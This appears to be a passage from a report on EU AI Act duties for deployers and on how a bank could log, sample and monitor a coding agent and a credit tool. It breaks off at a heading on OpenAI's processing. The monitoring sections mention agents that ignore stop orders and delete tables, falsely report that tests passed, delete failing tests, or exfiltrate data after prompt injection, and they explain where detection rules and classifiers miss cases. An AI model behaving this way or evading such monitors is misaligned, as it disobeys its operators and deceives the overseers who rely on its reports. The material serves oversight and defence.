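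For the credit tool, the application builder is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The company that trained the underlying model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, for which the Act has separate rules. So when the Act requires the bank to inform "the provider" of a problem with the tool, the bank must tell the builder. The Act doesn't require the bank to tell the model's developer, who may be the only party able to correct the cause.

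If the bank's own engineers write the credit tool, the bank is both provider and deployer, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use.

An organisation can be a deployer without running any software. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) quotes Commission guidelines under which a deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how people use it, which "does not necessarily require technical control". A company that lets its advertising agency decide whether to use AI is not a deployer, but one that chooses the agency's AI tools probably is. The guidelines concern the Act's transparency rules, but the Act has only one definition of deployer, so a bank that tells an outside loan processor which scoring tool to use is probably a deployer of that tool.

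A deployer can also become a provider, as the European Commission's *Article 25* page sets out. A bank becomes one if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, for example by rebranding the credit tool, although the contract may still assign the compliance work to the builder. It also becomes one if it substantially modifies the system, which means making a change that the provider didn't plan for when it assessed the system's conformity with the Act, and that affects this conformity or alters the system's intended purpose. A planned update wouldn't count, but retraining the tool on the bank's own loan files might.

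Finally, a deployer becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes the system high-risk. Suppose the bank buys its loan officers a subscription to a general chat assistant, and their manager tells them to paste in applications and ask which ones to approve. The bank may then be the provider of a credit-scoring system. If so, it would have to manage the system's risks, write technical documentation and monitor the system after release.

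The original provider must help in these cases. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specified that this help includes sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the new provider access for testing. Authorities can now fine an original provider that refuses. But the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. The chat assistant's seller could probably avoid this duty with one sentence in its terms, which would leave the bank responsible for a system it can't inspect.

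Some of these boundaries are unclear. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on substantial modification and on who is responsible for what along the value chain. These questions will come up often because AI systems change frequently.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus entered into force six days before that and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems such as the credit tool, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU's legislators said they postponed the rules because the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise compliance were both behind schedule.

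The Commission originally proposed tying the start to the availability of standards and guidance, but the legislators chose fixed dates. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore advises companies not to count on another extension.

The postponement covers three sections of the Act: the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of their providers and deployers. Several other provisions already apply.

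| Provision | What the Omnibus changed | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4: AI literacy of staff | Softer duty: support its development, with no guaranteed level | 2 February 2025; softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 4a: sensitive data for bias checks | New; extends the permission to deployers | 27 July 2026 |
| Article 25: when a deployer becomes a provider | More detail on the help the original provider owes | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
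| Article 26: duties of deployers | Wording unchanged | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 27: fundamental rights impact assessment | Deployers may refer to their data-protection assessment; the AI Office will supply a questionnaire | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 50: transparency | Extra time for some providers to mark AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, with that exception |
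| Article 72: monitoring by the provider | Guidance and a voluntary template replace a binding template | Not postponed itself, but has little effect before the high-risk rules start |

The guidance on Article 72 is due by 2 September 2027, so providers of Annex III systems may have only three months to use it before their duties begin. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, but it sets no deadline for them.

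If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale before the rules started. A builder that launches a credit tool in November 2027 could therefore sell the same design to more banks in 2029, and neither the builder nor those banks would have the high-risk duties. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

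The importance of this exemption for tools built on language models depends on whether replacing the model counts as a significant change. If it does, most exemptions would end quickly, because builders replace models often. Builders would also have a legal reason to keep an old model in the product, even when a newer one makes fewer mistakes.

### The duties in Article 26

The Omnibus did not change Article 26, so the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page is still current. The article requires the bank to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the credit tool according to the instructions. If the instructions exclude applicants with no credit history, a line in the staff handbook may not be enough. The bank could also set up its software to send those applications straight to a person.

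The bank must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it can organise this work as it likes.

The bank must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If its records leave out half the income of self-employed applicants, it has to correct them. This duty doesn't cover faulty credit bureau data added by the builder, because the bank doesn't control those data.

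The bank must monitor how the tool operates and, where relevant, inform the provider. If it has reason to think that the tool may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must also report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider.

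The duty to suspend is stricter than anything in the developers' usual terms, and it doesn't require proof of harm. If a loan officer shows that the tool keeps marking down applicants from one district, many of whom belong to an ethnic minority, the bank could well have reason to consider that there is a risk of discrimination. It would then have to stop using the tool while somebody investigates. This could be expensive, so its managers may be slow to accept that the officer has found a pattern.

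The duty to suspend applies only when use "in accordance with the instructions" may create a risk. If the bank discovers that its staff have been using the tool incorrectly, it must correct the misuse, but it may not have to tell the builder unless the misuse has caused a serious incident. The builder would still want to know, because other customers may be making the same mistake.

Article 26 also requires the bank to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. If it uses such a system on its own workers, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand. It must also cooperate with the authorities. Article 27 requires the bank to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Credit scoring is one of the few purposes for which private companies have to do this. The assessment must cover what the bank will do if a risk materialises,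 including how it will handle complaints.

### Monitoring by the provider's instructions

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use". This makes sense because the builder tested the credit tool and should know where it tends to fail, whereas most banks wouldn't know what to check. But the bank can then miss whatever the builder overlooked. If the instructions require a quarterly comparison of refusal rates by age, the bank can follow them faithfully without ever comparing rates by district.

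The builder can also use the instructions to get information that it couldn't collect itself. For example, the instructions could require the bank to record each time an officer overrules the tool and to send the builder a monthly count. No developer's usage policy requires this, but under Article 26 doing so would probably become part of the bank's legal duty. However, every extra task makes the tool harder to sell, so the builder has a commercial reason not to write such instructions.

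The provider needs this information for its own post-market monitoring under Article 72. The Act defines this as collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to find out whether the provider must correct or prevent something. The provider must gather data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. These data may come from deployers or other sources, though for a credit tool the bank holds the most useful data.

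Neither article specifies what the deployer must send or how often. Article 26 requires the bank to inform the provider "where relevant", which a compliance department could take to mean hardly ever. The provider must write a monitoring plan, and a careful provider would list the data it needs in that plan and repeat the list in its instructions and contracts. Otherwise it may end up monitoring only its own servers and the complaints that customers choose to send.

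Under Article 26, a financial institution fulfils the monitoring obligation by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law. A bank could therefore argue that it doesn't have to follow the builder's monitoring instructions. The builder could reply that the bank must still use the tool according to its instructions, which includes counting how often the tool is overruled. It is unclear who would win. The exception mentions only monitoring, so the safer assumption is that banks must still suspend risky systems and report serious incidents.

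This exception saves banks from duplicating work, since they already have staff who check credit models. But financial governance rules exist largely to keep banks sound. The checks should eventually detect a tool that approves bad loans, because those loans lose the bank money. Wrongly refusing good borrowers costs the bank much less, so that error may go unchecked.

The Omnibus lets deployers process data that data-protection law treats as especially sensitive, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The bank, for example, may need to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether the credit tool disadvantages an ethnic group. Previously the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data for this purpose. Deployers may do so only if it is strictly necessary and no other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would work.

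The permission doesn't oblige anyone to check for bias. The bank must not give other parties access to the sensitive data, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. The bank could tell the builder that the tool refuses one group twice as often as another with similar finances, but it couldn't send the sensitive data behind that finding. The builder would have to reproduce the problem from the bank's description or with test data.

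### Logs outside the deployer's control

Deployers must keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Banks must keep them as part of the documentation that financial law already requires. Six months would be too short to show much about a mortgage tool, because borrowers may take years to default.

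The builder probably holds most of the credit tool's logs. The Act requires providers, like deployers, to keep the logs they control, but this doesn't entitle the bank to read the builder's logs. Unless its contract provides for access, the bank could be responsible for monitoring the tool without being able to see most of its logs.

Because deployers have to keep only the logs they control, they also have an odd incentive to control fewer. A bank that buys the tool as a hosted service controls fewer logs, and so has a smaller duty to keep them, than a bank that runs it in its own cloud. Since an organisation can be a deployer without technical control, it might have to oversee a system, monitor it and report its failures without holding any logs.

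The logs may not contain the prompts and responses either. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events that help to identify risks and to monitor the system. It lists minimum contents for certain biometric systems, but not for credit scoring. A log of the time, the application number and the recommendation might satisfy the law, but it wouldn't show an investigator what information about the applicant the builder's software sent to the model.

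### The bank's coding agent

These high-risk duties probably don't apply to the bank's coding agent. Annex III doesn't include writing software, and the National Law Review notes that most AI falls into the "minimal risk" category. The answer would change if the bank used the agent's records to evaluate its programmers, because Annex III covers the management of workers.

Yet the agent may be more likely to do serious harm, because it acts largely unsupervised, perhaps with access to live databases, whereas an officer decides whether to follow the credit tool's recommendation. If the agent keeps running after being told to stop and deletes a table of repayment records, the high-risk rules don't require the bank to have kept a log, to suspend the agent or to tell anyone.

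The Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for, and autonomy alone doesn't make a system high-risk. One argument for this approach is that a loan applicant needs the law's protection because she can't inspect the tool that assesses her and may never learn that it was wrong, while a bank whose agent deletes the bank's records already has a strong reason to prevent another loss. But an agent could also harm people outside the bank, for example by leaking customers' data or attacking another company's server, and the fault in the model could recur at other organisations that use the same agent.

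Other laws may fill part of this gap. If the agent leaks personal data, for example, data-protection law may require the bank to notify the authorities. But that notification doesn't go to the model's developer, and it concerns the leak more than the behaviour that caused it.

The agent could also affect the bank's duties for the credit tool. If a programmer has the agent rewrite part of that tool, and the change affects whether the tool complies with the Act, the bank may have made a substantial modification and become its provider. A bank that doesn't review the agent's changes might not notice that its role has changed.

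AI literacy is one duty that does cover the coding agent. Since February 2025, it has applied to providers and deployers of all AI systems. The original text required them to do their best to ensure that their staff had "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. The Omnibus requires only that they help staff develop it, and they needn't guarantee a particular level for any individual. A short course on how coding agents fail might satisfy this duty and could help a programmer tell a disobedient agent from an ordinary software bug, but the duty doesn't require him to report what he sees.

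### How ready deployers are

There is little evidence on how well deployers are preparing. One account is *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* by Sharma, a consultancy founder who assessed about a dozen organisations over a year. He wrote it before the EU agreed to postpone the August 2026 deadline. He says his clients often spent weeks debating whether they were deployers or providers and then stopped.

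Many organisations didn't know which AI systems they had. When Sharma asked a room of staff to name them all, he usually heard three or four. Then human resources would mention a screening tool on trial, and the legal team would mention software that classified contracts. Few organisations had written down why they decided a system was or wasn't high-risk. As evidence of human oversight, organisations pointed to an organisational chart, which doesn't show who may overrule the system or when.

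The mid-sized companies did somewhat better on logs. Most had retention policies, but they often couldn't show that these covered their AI systems or that anybody knew how to retrieve the records. When he asks at what point they would suspend a system, or how they would record an incident, "the room often goes quiet".

Sharma gives no figures for how many organisations had each gap, and he sells the kind of help they lacked. Companies that hire a consultant may also be better or worse prepared than others. Large banks, which already keep inventories of their credit models, would probably do better than his clients. Still, his explanation is plausible. The organisations assumed that compliance was the vendor's job, but under the Act the vendor depends on its customers for information about how the system works in practice, so each side could easily be waiting for the other.

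### The United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 26. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends monitoring AI systems after deployment, but it is voluntary. Older sector-specific laws still bind deployers. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, entitles applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons, whether or not a model recommended the refusal. Colorado came close to the EU's approach with a 2024 law that, as enacted, required deployers of high-risk systems to run a risk-management programme, review each system every year, and report any discrimination they discovered to the state's attorney general within 90 days. Colorado's legislature postponed the law in 2025, so a lender should check the current text before relying on those duties.

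## Recording and detecting harmful behaviour inside one organisation

The developers' contracts mostly let customers design their own monitoring, and the AI Act prescribes few details even for high-risk systems. A bank that wants to know what its coding agent and credit tool are doing must therefore decide what to record, how to search the records and how long to keep them.

The bank has no established method to copy. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They concluded that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology were still at an early stage. They list logging across distributed infrastructure as one difficulty. At the bank, the coding agent, the cloud host, the code repository and the databases may each keep separate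 logs, in different formats and under different departments.

### What to record

For a chat assistant that only answers questions, logging prompts and responses may be enough. A coding agent also runs commands and changes files, and what the programmer types is only a small part of what the model receives. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research tool that saves the complete input before each call to the model, including the system prompt and whatever the agent has retrieved from its memory. It also saves every tool call and every change to the files in the agent's workspace. If the bank's agent sends a customer file to an unknown server, a log of the complete input can show whether prompt injection was the cause, which might clear the programmer.

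The research tool also records which model the researcher requested and which one the provider reported, because the same name may not always refer to the same model. These records could help the bank find out whether the agent's behaviour changed because the developer changed the model or the bank's engineers changed the instructions.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends logging permissions as well: the purpose a person approved, what the agent was allowed to do at the time of each call, who delegated that authority, and the result of any policy check. If the agent deletes a table, these fields show whether it got around a restriction or whether an administrator had given it too much access. Records that trace each piece of information to its source are the most expensive to keep and search, so the bank could reserve them for agents that can change live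 data.

The bank also needs the databases' audit logs, because they may hold the only evidence of later effects, such as a script that runs again at night and wipes a table. It should also record commands at the point where its software executes them. *A^2E* (2026), an auditing system for agents, works this way instead of relying on agents' own descriptions of what they did, which can be wrong. For example, an agent may report that the tests passed when it never ran them.

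The bank should store all this where the agent can't change it. NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with. An agent might delete its own logs without meaning to hide anything, for example if a programmer asked it to free up disk space.

Complete logs can be expensive. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories would find it impractical to retain and process every model call, reasoning step and tool call. They don't give a figure for the cost, which must depend on how many agents the bank runs and what they do. A reasonable compromise is to log a coding agent in full and keep much less from an assistant that searches the staff handbook.

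The bank is also limited to recording what the product exposes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes agent developers responsible for building the logging and deployers responsible for configuring and protecting it. Many products don't support this division of labour yet. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Ten offered detailed records of the agent's actions with visible reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only told users when they had reached a usage limit. For many of the products sold to businesses, the researchers couldn't tell whether a customer could monitor individual runs at all. Some of those products may have better logs than their public documentation suggests, so the bank should ask vendors about logging before it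 buys.

### Joining requests into whole tasks

One programming task can involve dozens of model calls and commands. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent logs, distinguishes systems that record individual calls from those that connect all the steps of one task. Only connected records would show an investigator that an agent opened a customer file at 10:02 and contacted an outside server at 10:05 as part of the same task.

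The bank can connect the steps by giving each task an identifier and attaching it to everything the agent does. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, represents each model call, tool call or agent run as a "span" (one timed step) and groups the spans of a task into a "trace". Engineers already use this format for ordinary software, so the bank may not need new tools to search the records.

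The identifier can get lost when one agent passes work to another. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write their own log. Engineers have to join the logs afterwards to follow a request through the system, which would be unnecessary if the agents passed the identifier along. Under the Singapore Consensus, whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents is responsible for keeping such records coherent. If the bank's agent hands work to a supplier's agent, the contract should specify which company operates that software.

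Some effects also appear after the task has ended, as with the script that runs at night. The bank can trace these more easily if the agent has its own account in each system instead of using the programmer's. The database log then shows that the agent, or something it left behind, made the change.

The bank should attach the programmer's identity as well. If he copies a few customer records in each of fifty tasks, no single task looks alarming, and the bank can detect the theft only by grouping the tasks by person.

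For the credit tool, the identifier can be the loan application number. It would link the tool's recommendation to the loan officer's decision, any complaint from the applicant and, years later, her repayment record. The application builder would need to store the same number with its prompts, or nobody could match its logs to the bank's.

### Detection rules and classifiers

The simplest way to detect a problem is a fixed rule, such as an alert whenever the agent deletes a table in a live database. Rules run quickly and need little compute, and the bank can easily explain to a programmer why one was triggered, but they detect only problems that somebody anticipated.

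Rules can cover sequences as well as single events. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) gives the example of an agent that receives sensitive data and then sends data out. A coding agent may do either of these things for good reasons, so a separate rule for each would produce many false alarms. A rule for the sequence produces fewer, but it works only if the bank has joined the records of both events.

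A language model can make judgements that a rule can't, such as whether an agent's actions made sense for the task. But an agent can generate dozens of records within seconds, and a large organisation may run hundreds of agents at once. *Efficient Auditing* therefore proposes using rules that need little computing power to select records for the language model to examine. A second model improves the rules and the first model's instructions, using harmful runs that the system missed and harmless runs that it flagged. A bank that has just deployed its first agent won't have examples of harmful runs, so its security staff would have to stage some.

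The bank must also decide when to run these checks. Checking a command before it runs can prevent damage, but it slows the agent down and costs money each time. Srikumar and Nguyen mention that one set of Anthropic's real-time classifiers could add more than 20% to the cost of running the model. An overnight check can take longer and consider the whole task, but it comes too late to save a deleted table. It would make sense to apply simple rules before any command that is hard to reverse, and leave the rest to a model that reviews the day's tasks at night.

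Monitoring software can also learn what the agent normally does and flag departures from it, such as an unusual order of tool calls or access to a database it has never used before. This can reveal harm that nobody thought to write a rule for. However, the software will also flag every new project, and if the agent has been reading files it shouldn't since its first day, the software will treat that as normal.

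These methods work less well for the credit tool, because each recommendation may look reasonable on its own. The bank has to compare many of them, for example by counting how often officers overrule the tool in each district. A difference between districts may have an innocent explanation, such as lower incomes, so someone who understands lending has to interpret the result.

### Sampling ordinary traffic

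Rules and classifiers can miss harmful behaviour, and the bank won't know how often unless somebody also reviews sessions they didn't flag. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes teams that already do this. They have a language model score its confidence in each of an agent's responses, and experts examine the low-scoring responses along with a random selection of the high-scoring ones. One of these teams automates insurance claims.

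A random sample also lets the bank estimate how common a fault is. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen sessions and find no sign of a particular fault, the bank can be about 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than one session in 100. To show with the same confidence that it affects fewer than one in 10,000, they would have to read about 30,000 sessions and find no sign of it. These figures assume that reviewers would recognise the fault. They may miss it if the agent's code works and the harm is that the agent opened a file it didn't need.

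A small sample can show the bank that its classifier misses a common fault, but it has almost no chance of including a rare, disastrous one. The bank can improve the odds by reading more of the sessions where a fault would do the most damage. For example, it could read one in 20 sessions where the agent changed live data, and one in 1,000 where the agent only answered questions.

### How long to keep the records

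The bank has good reasons to keep its logs well beyond the AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems. With old logs, it can search for newly discovered attacks and follow loans through to repayment or default.

But the logs contain a lot of personal information. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of the deployed agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data, although fewer than 30 respondents answered that question. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to keep personal data only for as long as they need it for a specified purpose, and the chance that it might be useful one day does not count as one. Employees and loan applicants can also ask for the data that the bank holds on them, which may include the logs' contents.

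Employment law matters because a log of the coding agent's activity also records what the programmer does. Anthropic's usage policy generally requires consent for tracking people's activity, but European data-protection authorities doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. A bank in the EU therefore usually needs a legal basis other than consent under the GDPR, even if its programmers have agreed. It must tell them about the monitoring and will probably have to assess the privacy risks first. In Germany, a company with a works council needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' conduct or performance. American law is generally more permissive, though New York requires private employers to notify new staff in writing of electronic monitoring.

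The bank can reconcile some of these demands by keeping different records for different periods. It might delete the full text of ordinary sessions after 60 or 90 days, but keep a short record of times, tools, permissions and model versions for two years. It would keep flagged sessions until it had closed the investigation. From the short records, the bank could still tell that an agent had contacted a suspicious server a year earlier, but not why.

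*Authorization Architectures* recommends removing sensitive fields from tool inputs before storing them. This reduces the harm if somebody steals the logs, but it can also destroy evidence. If a bank blanks out every account number in its logs, it won't know which customers to warn about a leak. The bank could instead replace each number with a code and let only a few people look up what the codes mean. The GDPR still treats the coded records as personal data, so the bank must delete them once it no longer needs them.

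### What the deployer sees better

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how much a developer can miss. The company analysed 998,481 tool calls from its API, which thousands of organisations use, but could not reliably tell which requests belonged to the same session. It could follow work from start to finish only in Claude Code, its own coding agent.

Anthropic also couldn't tell which actions were real. One of the riskiest groups of tool calls appeared to involve building secret ways to steal access keys, but the company believes many of the apparent data thefts were tests. When Claude ordered a financial trade, Anthropic didn't know whether the trade went through. A bank could check both in minutes using its own list of security tests and its trading records.

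The bank also knows who the user is. An unusual search of customer accounts is more suspicious from a programmer who resigned last week than from a fraud investigator, but a developer sees at most an account and perhaps a code for the user. It can be just as hard for a developer to tell whether people review the model's work. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the tool calls had a person involved in some way, but noted that an agent that looks autonomous on the company's API might have its work reviewed later. The bank knows whether its loan officers are supposed to review the credit tool's recommendations, and may know whether they do.

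Complaints and final outcomes also reach the bank, often late. Pan and colleagues found that most of the agents they studied had no quick test of whether their work was correct. Coding agents were an exception, because engineers can run the code. For AI agents used in insurance, errors showed up later as financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

### What the deployer sees worse

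A deployer that uses a model over an API can't see the model's internal calculations. The developer can examine them, for example to look for patterns that tend to accompany deception. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own machines could do the same, but few banks employ anyone who knows how.

The deployer may not see the model's full reasoning either. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often hide this text or return only a summary. Six of the 30 products studied by Staufer and colleagues showed summarised reasoning without a detailed record of the tools used. If the bank's agent considered asking for permission and rejected the idea, a summary might leave that out. The full text would help the bank tell a misunderstanding from disobedience, although what a model writes isn't always a complete account of why it acted.

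The bank also doesn't know how the model behaves at other organisations. If the agent deletes a failing test and reports that all tests pass, the bank can't tell whether this is a known weakness of the model, a new fault in the latest version or a result of its own instructions. If the developer had other customers' records, it could compare this case with theirs. It could also spot an attack spread over several customers' accounts.

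### Why rare faults require many customers' records

Suppose a model has a fault that occurs on average once in 10 million sessions, whichever customer is using it. A bank with 100,000 sessions a month should expect one case about every eight years. A thousand customers of that size have 100 million sessions a month between them, so together they should expect ten cases a month.

The bank might see a case sooner, since it has about an 11% chance of at least one in any given year. But its chance of two or more in the same year is below 1%, so any case it saw would almost certainly be a single strange session with nothing to compare it to.

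The bank could not conclude much from a year without any cases either. After 1.2 million sessions, it could be 95% confident only that the fault occurred less than about once in 400,000 sessions, a limit 25 times the true rate. More careful monitoring would not help, because even a bank that examined every session perfectly would wait about eight years on average for its first case.

Pooling the records doesn't reduce the share of alarms that are false. Suppose a classifier catches every real case but also flags one ordinary session in 1,000. The bank would then get about 10,000 false alarms for each real case, and the ratio would be the same for the thousand customers together. Pooling helps because it provides ten real cases a month to compare. If the agent ran the same odd command in seven of them, software could group those seven and show them to an engineer.

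Someone still has to collect the cases. If there are ten a month across all customers, and customers recognise half of them and report a fifth of those, the developer learns of one case a month. This is far more than any one customer would see, but it depends on customers reporting what looks to each of them like an isolated event.

Pooling cases across customers matters less when a single case does obvious damage. If a model deletes a bank's database, the bank knows that something is wrong, but it may still need other customers' cases to find out whether the cause was the model or the bank's own set-up.

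The calculation assumes that the fault is equally likely everywhere, which is not true if one customer's set-up causes it. Suppose the bank's engineers tell the agent to delete old test tables, but some live tables have similar names, and the agent deletes a live one in one session in 1,000. The bank will have about three cases a day, but the other 999 customers will have none, so their records won't help to detect the fault.

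The developer could easily overlook this fault, because it appears in only 100 of 100 million sessions. Even if the developer noticed the deletions, it might not know that the tables were live. The bank can find the cause by itself and fix it by changing one instruction.

Other faults occur only when the model is used with a particular set-up. For example, a model might misuse a type of database connector that only 20 of the 1,000 customers have installed.

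| Cause of the fault | Rate | Cases at one affected customer | Cases across 1,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 1 in 10 million sessions everywhere | One in about eight years | 10 a month, nearly always at different customers |
| The bank's own instructions | 1 in 1,000 sessions at the bank | 100 a month | 100 a month, all at the bank |
| The model with a particular connector | 1 in 200,000 sessions at 20 customers | One every two months | 10 a month, all at those 20 customers |

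The first and last faults both produce ten cases a month in total. The developer can tell these faults apart only if it knows which customers use the connector, and it may have to ask them. So pooling works best when customers describe their set-up along with their cases.

A pool could also cover products from different companies. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the same fault could appear under several brand names. Organisations could connect those cases only if each had recorded which model its product used.

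### What organisations do in practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* is the most useful independent study of how organisations check their agents. Pan and colleagues, who include researchers from universities, IBM and an Italian bank, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They focused on 86 systems in production or pilot use.

Of the 31 respondents who said how they evaluated these systems, 74% relied on people to check the output, about half used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. Many combined several methods. Most of the agents (68%) took no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

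These figures are encouraging, but the checks mostly concern whether the output is correct. A person who confirms that an agent's code works may not have checked what else the agent did. The researchers also recruited many respondents through their own networks and at events for people who build agents, so other organisations may check less.

Agents may also have become more independent since then. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, though most runs were still under a minute.

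The larger surveys of 2026 come from vendors of monitoring software, which have a commercial interest in showing that companies monitor too little. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) and IT-Online's *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (2026) report on a survey by Splunk, a Cisco company. Monte Carlo published the results of its own survey in *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026). Under30CEO's *AI Agent Monitoring Gap* summarises a survey by New Relic that covers financial firms separately.

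| Survey | Respondents | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Splunk (vendor), reported by Help Net Security and IT-Online | 2,050 IT and engineering staff in ten countries | 87% call monitoring AI a priority; 58% say they can reliably catch invented answers; 56% cannot measure things like response quality |
| Monte Carlo (vendor) | 260 engineers and leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees | 47% of those who build agents say they can easily trace a failure from end to end; 52% learn of problems from customer complaints |
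| New Relic (vendor), reported by Under30CEO | 278 IT and engineering staff in financial services, out of 2,575 overall | 22% of financial firms run agents without monitoring; 38% monitor agents, against 44% in the wider group |

The surveys used different questions, so their percentages can't be combined. "Monitoring" may also mean only checking whether the agent is running and how much it costs, so a firm that answered yes might not notice its agent copying customer data.

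Monte Carlo's results suggest that many organisations struggle to join their records. Most people who build agents said that tracing a failure meant combining several tools and logs or doing a lot of work by hand. Half of them also learn of problems from customers' complaints, which is worrying because by then someone has already been harmed.

Managers may not be aware of these difficulties. In the same survey, 82% of senior leaders said they had clear authority to intervene, but half had already discovered an agent using data or systems they hadn't known about.

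Splunk's survey also points to an organisational problem. According to Help Net Security, 38% of respondents said their organisation hadn't decided who was responsible for monitoring AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* reports that 42% said their main obstacle to observing AI was that another team was responsible for it.

Help Net Security gives the example of an agent that gets stuck in a loop and sends thousands of requests a minute to an internal system. Engineers would treat it as a performance problem, while the security team might suspect an attack. Even with complete logs, each team at the bank could wait for the other to investigate, unless the bank had already put one of them in charge of the agent.

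## Monitoring systems that keep the records with the customer

If the bank builds all of its own monitoring, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic learns anything from it. In 2026 both companies began to offer another arrangement, in which the developer supplies software that looks for misuse across many requests. The customer stores the records that the software reads, and its own staff handle the alerts. This arrangement arose from a dispute over who should hold the prompts and responses of the most capable models.

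### Anthropic's 30-day rule

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it announced that it would keep all prompts and responses for 30 days. The rule overrode zero data retention (ZDR) and covered cloud hosts as well as Anthropic's own API. It also extends to later models of similar ability. By late November, Anthropic's list of "Covered Models" consisted of versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos.

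*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why Anthropic wanted the records. The company had seen attempted misuse ranging from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some involving agents that acted destructively on their own. Some attackers had stolen business customers' credentials. A request from a stolen account looks like one from an employee, so the theft can be detected only by comparing the account's behaviour with what is normal for it. Anthropic also wanted to catch attacks spread over many sessions and accounts, which checks on single exchanges miss.

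The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI saw the same need to examine requests together. But the two companies disagreed about whether the developer had to hold the records.

A customer that refuses retention can't use the Covered Models under the standard terms, because Anthropic's API rejects its requests with an error message. But it can turn on 30-day retention for a single workspace, a part of its account with separate settings, and keep ZDR elsewhere. The bank could let its programmers use Fable in one workspace and run its customer-service agent in another, on an older model under ZDR.

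### What customers objected to

In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz quotes a report in which Anthropic admitted that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". The company also expected the rule to put its business at risk, especially if competitors didn't follow.

Some of the first complaints came from programmers. In lebovic's Hacker News thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, one user pointed out that Anthropic promised deletion after 30 days only "in almost all cases", which he read as permission to keep data for as long as the company wanted. That reading goes too far, although Anthropic does keep flagged material for up to two years. He also pointed out, more persuasively, that a coding agent's traffic can amount to a company's entire codebase. Thirty days of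 an agent's records could include most of the software the company owns, while a chat assistant's might reveal what employees were curious about.

Large companies had more specific reasons. Many treat any outside firm that stores their sensitive data as a special category of supplier, and before adding one they may have to notify all their own customers and amend their contracts. Law firms, banks and drug companies also work under rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal advice, unpublished financial results or reports on a drug's safety. If the bank's coding agent were modelling an unannounced takeover, an Anthropic reviewer who opened the session to check for hacking would learn about it.

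Anthropic held talks with more than 100 customers who wanted to keep using its models. It reports that most accepted that somebody should monitor the traffic over time, but didn't want an outsider to store and read it. Companies that objected to the monitoring itself may have gone elsewhere.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

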